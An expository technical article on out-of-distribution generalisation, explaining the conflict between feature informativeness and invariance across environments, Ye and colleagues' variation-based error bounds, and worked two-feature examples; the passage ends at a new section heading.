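# The trade-off between feature informativeness and invariance across environments

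## Why predictive features and stable features can conflict

Machine-learning models learn from labelled examples to predict a label, such as a diagnosis or an animal's species. Classical learning theory assumes that later examples come from the same source as the training examples, but in practice they often do not. For example, a hospital may replace its scanner, or a company may apply a model built on last year's customers to this year's. Researchers in out-of-distribution generalisation study how to build models that stay accurate after such changes. Much of their work follows the advice to keep the properties of the input that relate to the label in the same way everywhere and discard the rest. But the discarded properties may carry a good deal of information about the label, and a model without them predicts less accurately wherever their relationship to the label still holds.

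The usual illustration, from *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019), is a collection of photographs in which most cows stand in green pastures and most camels in deserts. A neural network can reach low training error by sorting green landscapes from beige ones, but it will then misclassify a cow on a sandy beach. Suppose the photographs come from two countries, and 80% of the cows in one and 90% in the other stand on grass. Each country is an environment, or domain, meaning a source of data with its own distribution. A feature is a number computed from the picture, such as the greenness of the background or a measure of the animal's shape. A representation is a list of features, and a classifier turns that list into a label.

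Ordinary training, which the literature calls empirical risk minimisation or ERM, picks the model with the lowest average error over the training environments and attaches no cost to differences between them. Greenness lowers that average, so ordinary training has every reason to use it. The usual yardstick for success is harsher. If $R^e(f)$ is the expected error of model $f$ in environment $e$, the aim is to make

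$$\max_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{all}} R^e(f)$$

small, where $\mathcal{E}_{all}$ contains every environment of interest, including those absent from training. Arjovsky (2019), in *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning*, a doctoral thesis, defends this worst-case error as the simplest adequate measure but grants that one very noisy environment can dominate it. The thesis also marks out where ordinary training is hard to beat. If new environments come from the same random process as the training environments, and one cares about average error and knows nothing else about the data, ERM is essentially the best available method.

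### Variation and informativeness

Describing the conflict precisely requires measuring how much a feature changes between environments and how well it separates the labels. Ye, Xie and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Theoretical Framework of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, define both measures using a distance $\rho$ between two probability distributions, for which they mostly use total variation. Bhattacharyya, Feng and Srivastava (2025), in *Approximating the Total Variation Distance between Gaussians*, define total variation distance as the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same set of outcomes. For distributions with densities $p$ and $q$, it equals $\frac{1}{2}\int |p(x)-q(x)|\,dx$. It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that never overlap.

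Write $\mathbb{P}(\phi^e|y)$ for the distribution of feature $\phi$ in environment $e$ among examples with label $y$. The variation of $\phi$ over a set of environments $\mathcal{E}$ is

$$\mathcal{V}(\phi,\mathcal{E}) = \max_{y}\ \sup_{e,e' \in \mathcal{E}} \rho\big(\mathbb{P}(\phi^e|y),\ \mathbb{P}(\phi^{e'}|y)\big).$$

In words: take one label, compare the feature's distribution under that label in two environments, and report the largest distance over all labels and pairs of environments. Informativeness compares labels and holds the environment fixed. With $K$ labels,

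$$\mathcal{I}(\phi,\mathcal{E}) = \frac{1}{K(K-1)} \sum_{y \neq y'} \min_{e \in \mathcal{E}} \rho\big(\mathbb{P}(\phi^e|y),\ \mathbb{P}(\phi^e|y')\big).$$

For each pair of labels, informativeness takes the distance between the feature's distributions in the environment where it separates the two labels worst, and then averages over the pairs. Ye and colleagues assume that all labels are equally common in every environment, so when there are only two labels, informativeness can be converted into an error rate. Nielsen (2014), in *Generalized Bhattacharyya and Chernoff upper bounds on Bayes error using quasi-arithmetic means*, derives that the lowest achievable error between two equally common classes is $\frac{1}{2}(1-\mathrm{TV})$, where TV is the total variation distance between them. A feature with informativeness 0.68 therefore permits an error of 0.16 or less in each environment, if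 the decision rule can be chosen separately for each.

Suppose a label is plus or minus 1, and a feature's mean equals the label in one environment and minus the label in another, with Gaussian noise of variance 1 in both. The feature separates the labels equally well in each environment and has informativeness 0.68, but any rule that fits one environment is wrong most of the time in the other. This reversal shows up only in the feature's variation across environments, which is also 0.68.

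### Three meanings of invariance

"Invariant" has at least three meanings in this literature, and the reversing feature helps to separate them.

A feature can be called stable if it has **the same distribution in every environment** when all labels are pooled. The reversing feature meets this criterion. In both environments its histogram consists of two overlapping bell curves centred on −1 and +1, and only the label that goes with each curve changes.

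A feature has **the same distribution given the label** if its histogram for each label is the same in every environment. This is zero variation as Ye and colleagues define it, and the reversing feature does not satisfy it.

Arjovsky and colleagues require a representation on which the same classifier is optimal in every environment. For squared error and cross-entropy (the usual loss for predicted probabilities), this means that a given feature value must imply the same expected label in every environment where it occurs. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (2023) uses the same idea to define a feature as stable if the distribution of the label given the feature does not depend on the environment, and unstable if it does.

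*Iterative Feature Matching* (2021) presents two assumptions as the main alternatives in the field. One is that the distribution of the feature given the label is the same across environments, and the other is that the distribution of the label given the feature is the same. If label proportions are equal across environments, the first assumption implies by Bayes' rule that the same predictor is best in all of them. This no longer follows when the proportions differ, because predicting a label that has become rarer requires stronger evidence.

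A feature can have a stable relationship to the label even when its own distribution changes between environments. In one of Arjovsky's examples, a feature $X_1$ has mean 1 in one environment and 2 in the other, and the label is $X_1$ plus noise. $X_1$ is the right prediction of the label in both environments, but its distribution shifts, both overall and for any given label value. Arjovsky notes that requiring equal overall distributions would leave only a constant.

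A claim of invariance means little unless it specifies what kind of invariance is meant. For example, *On the Limits of Maximal Coding Rate Reduction for Out-of-Distribution Generalisation* (2026) translates the invariance principle into a coding operator that must be optimal in all training environments, and finds that one operator can meet this requirement even when the relation between representation and label reverses.

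A constant feature, such as one that returns the number 7 for every picture, meets all three conditions if the label proportions are the same in every environment. Its variation and informativeness are both zero, and a classifier that uses only this feature has an error of one half when there are two equally common labels. Arjovsky and colleagues describe regression on no features at all as "invariant, but of weak predictive power". Their method therefore minimises training error subject to the invariance condition, and practical versions replace the condition with a penalty of adjustable weight.

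### Two features, three environments

In a small numerical example of the conflict, the label $Y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. The stable feature is $S = Y + \text{noise}$ and the unstable one is $U = aY + \text{noise}$, where $a$ depends on the environment. The two noise terms are independent Gaussians with variance 1. The training environments have $a = 0.5$ and $a = 1.5$. The unseen environment has $a = -1$, so the relation between $U$ and $Y$ changes sign.

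The model forms a score $w_S S + w_U U$ and predicts the sign of the score. Among examples with label plus 1, the score is Gaussian with mean $w_S + a\,w_U$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{w_S^2 + w_U^2}$. The error is the probability that it falls below zero:

$$\text{error}(a) = F\!\left(-\frac{w_S + a\,w_U}{\sqrt{w_S^2 + w_U^2}}\right),$$

with $F$ the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian. By symmetry the other label has the same error. For weights 2 and 1 the fraction is $2.5/\sqrt{5} = 1.118$ at $a = 0.5$ and $3.5/\sqrt{5} = 1.565$ at $a = 1.5$, which gives errors of 0.132 and 0.059 and an average of 0.095. At $a = -1$ the fraction drops to $1/\sqrt{5} = 0.447$ and the error rises to 0.327.

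Variation and informativeness both follow from the total variation distance between two Gaussians, which is $2F(d/2\sigma) - 1$ when they have the same standard deviation $\sigma$ and their means are a distance $d$ apart. For variation, $d$ is $w_U$, the shift in the mean between the two training environments. For informativeness, $d$ is the distance between the means for the two labels at $a = 0.5$, the environment where they are closer together.

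| Stable : unstable | Average training error | Worst training error | Error at $a=-1$ | Variation (training) | Informativeness (training) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 : 0 | 0.159 | 0.159 | 0.159 | 0 | 0.68 |
| 2 : 1 | 0.095 | 0.132 | 0.327 | 0.18 | 0.74 |
| 1 : 1 | 0.091 | 0.144 | 0.500 | 0.28 | 0.71 |

With the stable feature alone, the error is the same in every environment. Adding the unstable feature at half weight cuts the average training error by two fifths but doubles the error in the unseen environment. Equal weights reduce the training error slightly further, but the model does no better than chance at $a = -1$, where the two features' contributions to the mean score cancel. The weighted sum with the lowest average training error, 0.090, weights the stable feature about 1.26 times as heavily as the unstable one and has an unseen error of 0.436. A modeller who chose the weights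 by average training error would end up close to this ratio.

This can happen even when the unstable feature is the worse predictor. $U$ alone has an average training error of 0.188, which is higher than that of $S$. It helps because its noise is independent of the noise in $S$, so one often corrects the other. Arjovsky's thesis gives a more extreme example, a regression in which the unstable variable is by far the better predictor in both training environments. In the milder of the two environments, the mean squared error is about 0.01 with the unstable variable and 1 with the stable one.

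Minimising the worst training error instead of the average still leaves an error of 0.327 in the unseen environment. In the example, this approach gives exactly the 2:1 weighting, which is the best possible rule for the harder training environment, $a = 0.5$, and does better still at $a = 1.5$. The 2:1 weighting also has the highest informativeness that any weighted sum can reach, since informativeness here equals one minus twice the worst training error. Arjovsky and colleagues prove more generally that, under regularity conditions, a model that minimises the worst training error is a stationary point of some weighted average of the training environments' errors. Such a procedure interpolates between the training environments, and no reweighting of $a = 0.5$ and $a = 1.5$ produces a case with negative $a$.

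The nonzero variation in the training data does serve as a warning. Over all three environments, the variation of the 2:1 score grows from 0.18 to 0.42 and that of the 1:1 score from 0.28 to 0.62, while the stable feature's variation stays at zero. Ye and colleagues assume a limit on such growth beyond the training environments, which they express as an "expansion function".

Whether an invariance condition detects a difference between training environments depends on the form of invariance and on the loss. Let $t$ be the 1:1 score. The log-odds of label plus 1 are $1.5t$ in one training environment and $2.5t$ in the other, so the best probability forecast differs and the score fails the same-best-predictor condition under cross-entropy. Under 0-1 loss, which only counts mistakes, the score passes because predicting the sign of $t$ is the best use of it in both environments.

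The stable feature is not always the right choice. The 2:1 weighting has a lower error than $S$ alone whenever $a$ exceeds about 0.24, and the 1:1 weighting does whenever $a$ exceeds about 0.41. With $a = 1$ in the unseen environment, equal weights would have given an error of 0.079, half that of $S$ alone. Dropping $U$ helps only if the predictor must handle small or negative values of $a$. If $a = -1$ is possible, no fixed weighted sum has a worst-case error below 0.159.

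The word "fixed" matters there because at $a = -1$ the weights 1 and minus 1 also give an error of 0.079. $U$ is still informative, but in the opposite direction. The central theorem of *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* shows that a model can learn how to use the unstable feature in a new environment by using predictions from the stable feature in place of the missing labels. This requires the two features to be independent given the label and the environment, as they are in this example. The method also needs unlabelled data from the new environment, so it can't help a model that must work there immediately.

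### When there is no conflict

Requiring features to be stable can discard predictive information, and how much is lost varies from problem to problem. The loss can be large when the environment affects the label directly, as when two hospitals treat patients with the same symptoms but different underlying rates of disease. *Robust Representation Learning through Explicit Environment Modeling* (2026) points out that in such problems no representation can, in general, make the label independent of the environment. *Fundamental Limits and Tradeoffs in Invariant Representation Learning* (2020) similarly concludes that representations that hide which environment an example came from can lose accuracy if the environment is informative about the label. Some information is also shared by only some of the environments, and *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts*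 (2026) argues that requiring invariance across all environments may discard it.

*Generative Classifier for Domain Generalization* (2025) presents a theorem that restricting a model to domain-invariant features raises its training error. The paper adds that loosening the invariance requirement may reduce an upper bound on the error in new environments. Reducing this bound does not guarantee a smaller error, but the break-even values of $a$ above show how both could fall together.

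The conflict disappears when the stable features contain all the information about the label that the unstable features provide. Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues (2021), in *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, call such stable features fully informative. Formally, the label is independent of the input given the stable features in every environment. If this condition fails in any environment, they call the stable features partially informative. In the two-feature example, $S$ is only partially informative because $U$ adds independent evidence about $Y$.

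The conflict disappears if the unstable feature in the example is instead a noisy copy of the stable one, $U = aS + \text{noise}$, with the same values of $a$. Once $S$ is known, $U$ adds only noise. Weighting the two features equally gives an average training error of 0.190, compared with 0.159 for $S$ alone, so the stable model now also has the lower training error.

Ahuja and colleagues think that predictive and stable features don't conflict in principle in most human-labelled datasets, because people label the animal and ignore the grass. An exception is a blurred picture, where the labeller may rely on the background. If so, in pictures of cows and camels, shape would determine the label completely, while greenness would usually but not always match it. Arjovsky observes that with unlimited data from varied enough pictures, ordinary training would settle on shape.

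Even when predictive and stable features do not conflict, ordinary training may not find the stable solution. Ahuja and colleagues construct a classification problem with two features that each take the values 0 and 1. The stable feature equals the label, and the unstable feature usually agrees with it. Every linear classifier of a certain form that gives the stable feature the larger weight, say 2 against 1, makes no training errors, so the training error does not favour the classifier that ignores the unstable feature. If the unstable feature takes the value minus 10 in a new environment, the classifier with weights 2 and 1 assigns label 0 to an example whose label is 1.

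## An error bound built from variation and informativeness

Training data alone cannot show how much a feature's variation will grow in unseen environments, so any guarantee for those environments requires assuming a limit on that growth. Ye and colleagues call their version of this limit the expansion function, and use it to derive upper and lower bounds on the extra error a model can make outside its training environments.

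### The expansion function

Let $\mathcal{E}_{avail}$ be the set of training environments. An expansion function $s$ converts a feature's variation over the training environments into an upper bound on its variation over all environments. It must be increasing, and it must satisfy $s(x) \ge x$ because adding environments can never shrink the largest difference between them. It must also satisfy $s(0)=0$ and approach 0 as $x$ does. This behaviour near zero is the main part of the assumption, because it requires a feature that barely varies in training to barely vary in any environment.

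Ye and colleagues do not ask this of every feature. They call a problem $(s,\delta)$-learnable if, for every feature $\phi$ in the class under consideration,

$$\mathcal{I}(\phi,\mathcal{E}_{avail}) \ge \delta \;\Longrightarrow\; \mathcal{V}(\phi,\mathcal{E}_{all}) \le s\big(\mathcal{V}(\phi,\mathcal{E}_{avail})\big).$$

The number $\delta$ is an informativeness threshold, included because uninformative features can vary erratically. For example, the brightness of one corner of a picture may be the same in all training environments but differ in a new one. No expansion function could cover that feature, since $s(0)$ must be 0, but a classifier has little reason to use it.

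The two-feature example is learnable even with $\delta = 0$ if the class contains only weighted sums of $S$ and $U$. Let $u = |w_U|/\sqrt{w_S^2+w_U^2}$ be the share of $U$ in the score. The coefficient $a$ spans a range of 1 over the training environments and 2.5 over all three, so the variation is $2F(0.5u)-1$ in training and $2F(1.25u)-1$ overall. The second is at most 2.5 times the first, so $s(x)=2.5x$ works. For a benchmark of coloured digits, Ye and colleagues likewise derive a linear function whose slope is a ratio of two ranges.

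If all environments have identical distributions, the definition holds with $s(x)=x$ and $\delta=0$, and the problem reduces to ordinary supervised learning. At the other extreme, the definition cannot be met if every training picture with label 0 has a red background and every one with label 1 a blue background, and all unseen environments reverse the rule. Background colour then has variation 0 and informativeness 1 in training, but variation 1 over all environments. An expansion function would need $s(0) \ge 1$, which the definition forbids. Raising $\delta$ doesn't help, because no feature is more informative than colour. Ye and colleagues point out that nobody could tell from such training data whether the task was to recognise digits or colours.

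A small change allows an expansion function to cover the colour feature, but doesn't make the feature any safer. If colour contradicts the label in 1% of the pictures in one training environment, 2% in another and 98% in the unseen one, its variation is 0.01 across the training environments and 0.97 across all three. Any expansion function $s$ that covers this increase must reach 0.97 at $x=0.01$, so a bound built on it guarantees almost nothing. The steepness of $s$ therefore matters more than whether a problem counts as learnable.

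The threshold also offers less protection than the example of the bright corner suggests. Suppose an irrelevant variable $N$ is Gaussian with variance 1, and its mean is 0 in both training environments and 3 in the unseen one. A threshold above zero excludes $N$ but not $S + 0.1N$, where $S$ is the stable feature. This mixture has an informativeness of 0.680, against 0.683 for $S$. Its variation is zero in training and about 0.12 over all environments, so no expansion function exists for any $\delta$ up to 0.68. Learnability thus depends on the class of features as well as on the environments. If the class allows weighted sums, adding a small multiple of an irrelevant variable to a stable feature is enough to make the problem unlearnable.

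### From one feature to a representation

A neural network usually computes many features. Ye and colleagues split a model into a feature extractor $h$, which outputs $d$ numbers, and a top classifier $g$, which turns these numbers into a prediction. They measure the whole representation by its worst directions:

$$\mathcal{V}^{\sup}(h,\mathcal{E}_{avail}) = \sup_{\|\beta\|=1} \mathcal{V}(\beta^\top h,\mathcal{E}_{avail}), \qquad \mathcal{I}^{\inf}(h,\mathcal{E}_{avail}) = \inf_{\|\beta\|=1} \mathcal{I}(\beta^\top h,\mathcal{E}_{avail}).$$

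Here $\beta$ is a list of weights and $\beta^\top h$ is a weighted sum of the features. Features that look stable one at a time can change jointly, so computing the variation of each feature separately and taking the largest would be simpler but could miss these changes.

Ye and colleagues illustrate this with two features and two environments. Given label $y$, which is $+1$ or $-1$, the features are Gaussian with variance 1 and have means $(4y, 4y)$ in one environment and $(4y,-4y)$ in the other. With the labels pooled, each feature has the same distribution in both environments, with peaks at 4 and −4. But the joint distributions of the two features hardly overlap, because the points cluster around $(4,4)$ and $(-4,-4)$ in one environment and around $(4,-4)$ and $(-4,4)$ in the other.

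As printed, the example doesn't quite fit the paper's definition of variation, because for a fixed label $y$ the mean of the second feature changes from $4y$ to $-4y$. Its variation is therefore almost 1, and a feature-by-feature check would detect the problem.

The example can be fixed by assigning the same four corners to the labels differently. In the first environment, label $+1$ occupies $(4,4)$ and $(-4,-4)$ equally often, and label $-1$ occupies the other two corners in the same way. In the second environment, the labels are swapped. Each feature now has zero variation, even within a label. Yet a classifier that predicts $+1$ when the two features have the same sign is almost always right in the first environment and almost always wrong in the second. The sum of the features does vary. For label $+1$, it is near $8$ or $-8$ in the first environment and near $0$ in the second, and its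 variation is about $0.99$.

Checking every weighted sum is enough in principle, because the distributions of all weighted sums together determine the joint distribution. The proof of the general bound uses a quantitative version of this fact.

### Two upper bounds

The quantity that Ye and colleagues bound is the out-of-distribution gap,

$$\mathrm{err}(f) = \max_{e\in\mathcal{E}_{all}} R^e(f) - \max_{e\in\mathcal{E}_{avail}} R^e(f),$$

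for a loss between 0 and $C$ and equally common labels. They note that unequal label proportions would add another term.

With a single score and two labels, if the score's distribution given a label changes by a total variation distance $v$, its expected loss for that label changes by at most $Cv$. Averaging over labels gives a gap of at most $C$ times the variation over all environments, and learnability caps that variation at $s(\mathcal{V}(\phi,\mathcal{E}_{avail}))$. In the two-feature example, the 2:1 score has a gap of $0.327-0.132=0.195$, well below its variation of 0.42 over all environments.

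With $d$ features and an arbitrary top classifier, the joint distribution matters and the argument becomes harder. The general theorem assumes that, given the label, $h$ has a square-integrable density $p$ in every environment. It also assumes that for some $\alpha>0$

$$\int p(h)\,|h|^\alpha\,dh \le M_1 \quad\text{and}\quad \int |\hat p(t)|\,|t|^\alpha\,dt \le M_2,$$

where $\hat p$ is the Fourier transform of $p$. The condition on $p$ makes very large feature values rare, and the one on $\hat p$ makes the density smooth. If the problem is $(s,\delta)$-learnable with $\delta = \mathcal{I}^{\inf}(h,\mathcal{E}_{avail})$ and total variation as the distance, then

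$$\mathrm{err}(f) \le O\Big(s\big(\mathcal{V}^{\sup}(h,\mathcal{E}_{avail})\big)^{\alpha^2/(\alpha+d)^2}\Big).$$

The proof starts by bounding the gap by $C$ times the integrated difference between two densities of $h$. It discards feature vectors longer than some radius $r_1$, which adds an error of order $r_1^{-\alpha}$. Within the radius, it writes the densities as sums of waves and discards frequencies above $r_2$, which adds an error of order $r_1^d r_2^{-\alpha}$. The remaining frequencies depend only on weighted sums of the features, because the Fourier transform of a density $p$ of $h$ along a direction $\beta$ is the Fourier transform of the density of $\beta^\top h$. Learnability limits how much each weighted sum can change, so these frequencies contribute a term of order $r_1^d r_2^d s$, where $s = s(\mathcal{V}^{\sup})$.

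Balancing the two terms that involve $r_2$ gives $r_2 = s^{-1/(\alpha+d)}$, up to constants, and leaves $r_1^d s^{\alpha/(\alpha+d)}$. Balancing this remaining term against $r_1^{-\alpha}$ gives $s^{\alpha^2/(\alpha+d)^2}$. Each cut-off multiplies the exponent by $\alpha/(\alpha+d)$, so the fraction appears squared.

If the top classifier is linear, so that $f(x)=Ah(x)+b$, and the loss is a sum of separate losses for each output, Ye and colleagues prove the much better bound

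$$\mathrm{err}(f) \le O\big(s(\mathcal{V}^{\sup}(h,\mathcal{E}_{avail}))\big).$$

Each output is a weighted sum of features plus a constant, so the single-score argument applies to each output. The proof needs no Fourier transform and no assumption about $\alpha$. A truncated squared loss has the required form, but the ordinary error rate with three or more labels does not, because it depends on which output is largest. With two labels, the decision depends only on the difference between the outputs, which is also a weighted sum, so the single-score argument applies to the error rate too.

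### What the general bound is worth in high dimension

The networks in Ye and colleagues' experiments produce $d = 2048$ features. The table shows the exponent for several values of $\alpha$, and the result of raising $s(\mathcal{V}^{\sup}) = 0.01$ to that exponent.

| $\alpha$ | Exponent at $d=2048$ | 0.01 raised to the exponent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00000024 | 0.999999 |
| 100 | 0.0022 | 0.990 |
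| 2,048 | 0.25 | 0.316 |
| 20,480 | 0.826 | 0.022 |
| 204,800 | 0.980 | 0.011 |

With $\alpha=100$, $s$ would have to be about $10^{-139}$ to bring the last column down to one half. Reducing variation lowers the bound usefully only when $\alpha$ is many times $d$. Ye and colleagues remark that Gaussian features with bounded means and variances meet this condition and give an almost linear rate.

The constant hidden in the $O(\cdot)$ grows along with the exponent. The proof gives this constant explicitly, including the factors $M_1^{d/(\alpha+d)}$ and $M_2^{\alpha d/(\alpha+d)^2}$. For a standard Gaussian vector with 2048 entries and $\alpha = 10d$, their product exceeds $10^{7000}$, while the loss never exceeds $C$. The general theorem establishes that the gap vanishes as variation goes to zero, but it gives no usable error figure for a network of this size.

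The informativeness condition is also hard to meet in high dimension. Suppose there are two labels and $h$ is Gaussian with the same covariance for both. In any environment, the two means differ along a single direction. With two or more features, some weighted sum of them therefore has the same mean for both labels, and its informativeness is zero. This makes $\mathcal{I}^{\inf}$ zero, so the theorem requires an expansion function that covers uninformative features too. When Ye and colleagues measured features on Office-Home, a set of object pictures in four styles, they found no such function at $\delta=0$.

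The linear theorem also assumes this condition, but its proof uses only the weighted sums that the classifier computes, so it would be enough for those sums to be informative. This weaker condition is a more realistic basis for a guarantee about a linear classifier on a large network.

### Why a higher threshold can help or hurt

The same problem can be learnable with many pairs of $s$ and $\delta$. A higher threshold $\delta$ excludes more features, so the expansion function $s$ has fewer to cover and can be flatter. A flatter function lowers the bound for any fixed amount of variation. But the model's own features must also meet the higher threshold, and the easiest way may be to use cues that work well only in particular environments. Those cues increase the variation at which $s$ is evaluated.

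If $s$ is a straight line with slope $k$, the linear bound is proportional to $k$ times the variation. If a higher threshold cuts the slope from 6 to 3, the bound halves when variation stays the same, doesn't change when variation doubles, and grows by half when it triples. Ye and colleagues conclude that the bound can rise or fall, and regard the balance between slope and variation as the essence of choosing between models.

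The two-feature example shows the unfavourable case. The stable feature alone has an informativeness of 0.683 and no variation, so its bound on the gap is zero, but an informativeness threshold of 0.70 excludes it. To reach 0.70, the weight of $U$ must be at least 0.08 times that of $S$, which produces a variation of 0.03 in training and 0.08 over all environments. For a threshold of 0.73, the minimum weight is 0.31 times that of $S$, and the variations are 0.12 and 0.29. Raising the threshold does not make the expansion function flatter, because the growth in variation depends only on the share of $U$.

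Low variation is not enough either, because the theorems bound only the gap. A predictor that ignores its input has a gap of zero and an error of one half. A guarantee for the worst unseen error is therefore the worst training error plus the bound on the gap. In the two-feature example, with the tightest expansion function and the single-score bound, this total is 0.159 for $S$ alone. For the 2:1 score it is $0.132+0.424=0.556$, a guarantee worse than guessing, although that score's actual worst error is 0.327. The 2:1 score reduces training error slightly, but its added variation increases the bound by more, and no other mixture of $S$ and $U$ has a better guarantee than $S$ alone.

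### The lower bound and its construction

An upper bound might simply be too pessimistic. To show that dependence on $s$ is unavoidable, Ye and colleagues prove a lower bound for the error rate. Their theorem covers expansion functions that have a finite slope above 1 at zero and stay above some line $kx$, with $k>1$, on an interval from 0 to $t$. For each such function they construct a learnable problem in which the best classifier on a representation with $\mathcal{V}^{\sup}=\varepsilon \le t/2$ satisfies

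$$\mathrm{err}(f) \ge C_0\, s(\varepsilon),$$

where $C_0$ is a positive constant. The distance here is the symmetric Kullback–Leibler divergence. For two Gaussians with variance 1 it equals half the squared distance between their means.

The problem has two training and two unseen environments, a label $y = \pm 1$ and two coordinates with Gaussian noise of variance 1. The stable coordinate $z$ has mean $\sqrt{t}\,y$ in every environment. The unstable coordinate $\eta$ has mean $a_e y$, where $a_e$ is $-\sqrt{t/2}$ and $\sqrt{t/2}$ in the training environments and $-\sqrt{kt/2}$ and $\sqrt{kt/2}$ in the unseen ones. If $u$ is again the share of the unstable coordinate in a weighted sum, the variation is $tu^2$ across the training environments and $ktu^2$ across all environments, so the expansion function is exactly $kx$. Under the restriction $\varepsilon\le t/2$, all features in the representation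 must be multiples of one score, because two scores that were not multiples of each other could be combined to isolate $\eta$, whose variation $t$ exceeds $\varepsilon$.

When $t=2$ and $k=4$, the mean of $\eta$ is $-y$ and $y$ in the training environments, and $-2y$ and $2y$ in the unseen ones. With $u=0.5$, the score has a worst training error of 0.234 and a worst overall error of 0.411, a gap of 0.177. The stable coordinate alone has an error of 0.079 in every environment.

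The stable coordinate is therefore the better predictor in training as well. The unstable one has opposite signs in the two training environments, so when the two are pooled in equal amounts, its distribution is the same for both labels. It doesn't help even when combined with $z$, and including it in the score raises the average training error from 0.079 to 0.138. A learner that minimised either the average or the worst training error would give $\eta$ no weight. The lower bound arises only because the theorem fixes a positive variation in advance and then considers the best classifier on that representation.

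The informativeness measure does not detect this because it ignores sign. With $t=2$, $\eta$ behaves in training exactly like the reversing feature and has the same informativeness of 0.68 in total variation, so a threshold intended to keep useful features would also keep $\eta$. Pooling the training environments before measuring the distance between labels would give $\eta$ an informativeness of zero.

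The construction shows that variation in training can lead to a proportionate loss in other environments, but not that a learner incurs this loss by seeking predictive features. Showing that would require the unstable feature to help in all training environments, as $U$ does with $a=0.5$ and $a=1.5$.

The upper and lower bounds also use different distances, so they do not directly match. However, the proof of the lower bound includes a stronger intermediate result, that the gap is at least proportional to $u$. For small $u$, total variation is also proportional to $u$, whereas the Kullback–Leibler divergence is proportional to $u^2$. The gap in this construction therefore shrinks no faster than linearly in total variation, so the linear rate in the upper bound cannot be improved in general.

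### Later uses and refinements

Several papers from 2026 replace the expansion function with another assumption about which changes can occur. *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Aaronson, Lee and Li, 2026) starts with a classifier trained on cat and dog pictures whose top-left pixel is always red. Nothing in the training data rules out a classifier that swaps the two labels when the pixel is yellow. Its output is an informative feature with no variation in training, but it reverses when the pixel changes. In Ye and colleagues' terms, the problem is unlearnable if the feature class contains this feature, even though nobody expects a practical system to fail this way.

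Aaronson and colleagues exclude the strange classifier by favouring rules that use few inputs. Suppose the true rule uses at most $k$ of $n$ inputs, and the learner considers only rules of this kind. After roughly $(v + k\log n)/\epsilon$ training examples, ignoring logarithmic factors, with high probability every such rule that fits the training labels has error at most $\epsilon$. Here $v$ is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the rules are once the inputs are fixed. The guarantee extends to any test distribution that agrees with the training distribution on the inputs used by the learned rule and the true rule. All other inputs may change arbitrarily, so the total variation distance between the two full distributions may be 1.

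This approach needs only one training environment and bounds the error itself, but it doesn't help when the colour rule reverses. If shape and colour each count as one input, a rule based on either is equally sparse, and the joint distribution of the two inputs changes at test time. The condition therefore fails in the same case as Ye and colleagues' condition.

Behnam and Wang (2026), in *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning*, ask which kind of invariance a representation should satisfy. They require zero variation when the label causes the features, as a disease causes symptoms. When features cause the label under one form of hidden confounding, they instead require the label's distribution given the representation to be stable, and argue that enforcing zero variation can discard the causal signal. Their method uses the training data to choose among three invariance conditions.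 For problems of the second type, a small value in Ye and colleagues' bound may come with a high training error.

Bounds in this field commonly limit only a gap. Bhattacharjee, Rittler and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Beyond Discrepancy*, observe that bounds based on the discrepancy between training and target distributions rarely guarantee high accuracy on the target. They assume instead that an unknown projection of the features unites the two distributions, and show that a learner then needs much less target data.

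Other researchers have turned the bound into training methods. *MiraGe* (Shi, Lu and colleagues, 2025) applies it to detecting AI-generated images, treating each image generator as a source of variation. The method pulls images of each class towards the embedding of the word "Real" or "Fake" and pushes the classes apart. With Stable Diffusion 1.4 as the only generator in its training data, the detector reached 92.6% accuracy on GenImage, a benchmark with images from eight generators.

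The theory behind the method is weaker than that result. The restated bound omits $s$, and with it the only term that describes how different an unseen generator may be. It also uses the total variation distance between the image features and a single point, the embedding of the word. For features with a continuous distribution, that distance is always 1, however tightly they cluster, so the bound cannot reflect the improvement from training.

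*HYPO* (Bai, Ming and colleagues, 2024) had earlier supplied a loss function for reducing variation, which the original work lacks. The method places all features on a sphere and pulls each example towards a prototype for its class while pushing the prototypes apart. If the average inner product between examples and their prototypes is at least $1-\epsilon$, the paper bounds $\mathcal{V}^{\sup}$ by a term of order $\epsilon^{1/3}$ plus terms for sample size and network complexity. An $\epsilon$ of 0.001 contributes about 0.1, up to constants. *HYPO*, too, omits $s$ from its summary of the error bound.

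This result cannot hold for total variation, because two environments can form tiny clusters near the same prototype that don't overlap, and the total variation distance between them is then 1. The result can hold for a distance that depends on how far apart the clusters are, such as the Wasserstein distance, but Ye and colleagues' upper bounds require total variation. Combining the two theorems would require a further assumption, such as that the loss changes smoothly with the features.

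Bai and colleagues also write that a problem becomes learnable when the learned features separate the classes well. The reversed colour rule is a counterexample, because colour separates the training classes perfectly. *On the Limits of Maximal Coding Rate Reduction for Out-of-Distribution Generalisation* gives a stronger one, for a training objective that rewards compact, well-separated classes. It proves that a representation using only an unstable feature can come arbitrarily close to the objective's optimum while its error in a new environment approaches 100%, even if every possible test input can also occur in training. In an experiment on bird photographs, 95% of the training birds appeared against their usual background, land or water. A network trained with this objective classified only 10.9% of waterbirds on land correctly.

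Another approach is to seek a small error gap with high probability instead of in the worst case. Dong, Gong and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Distribution Matching Help Domain Generalization*, assume that training and test environments come from the same random process. They show that a fixed predictor's average error over the test environments differs from its overall average error by at least $\epsilon$ with probability at most $(\sigma/\epsilon)\sqrt{2I}$. Here $I$ is the mutual information between an example and its environment, and $\sigma$ is at most one half for an error rate. With $I=0.01$, $\epsilon=0.2$ and $\sigma=1/2$, the bound is about 0.35.

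This replaces the unknown expansion function with an assumption about how environments arise. A rare environment with $a=-1$ would then count in proportion to its probability, and using $U$ could be better. Dong and colleagues minimise the training error as well as the gap, so a constant predictor is not preferred merely because it is perfectly stable.

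## Two million image features measured on Office-Home

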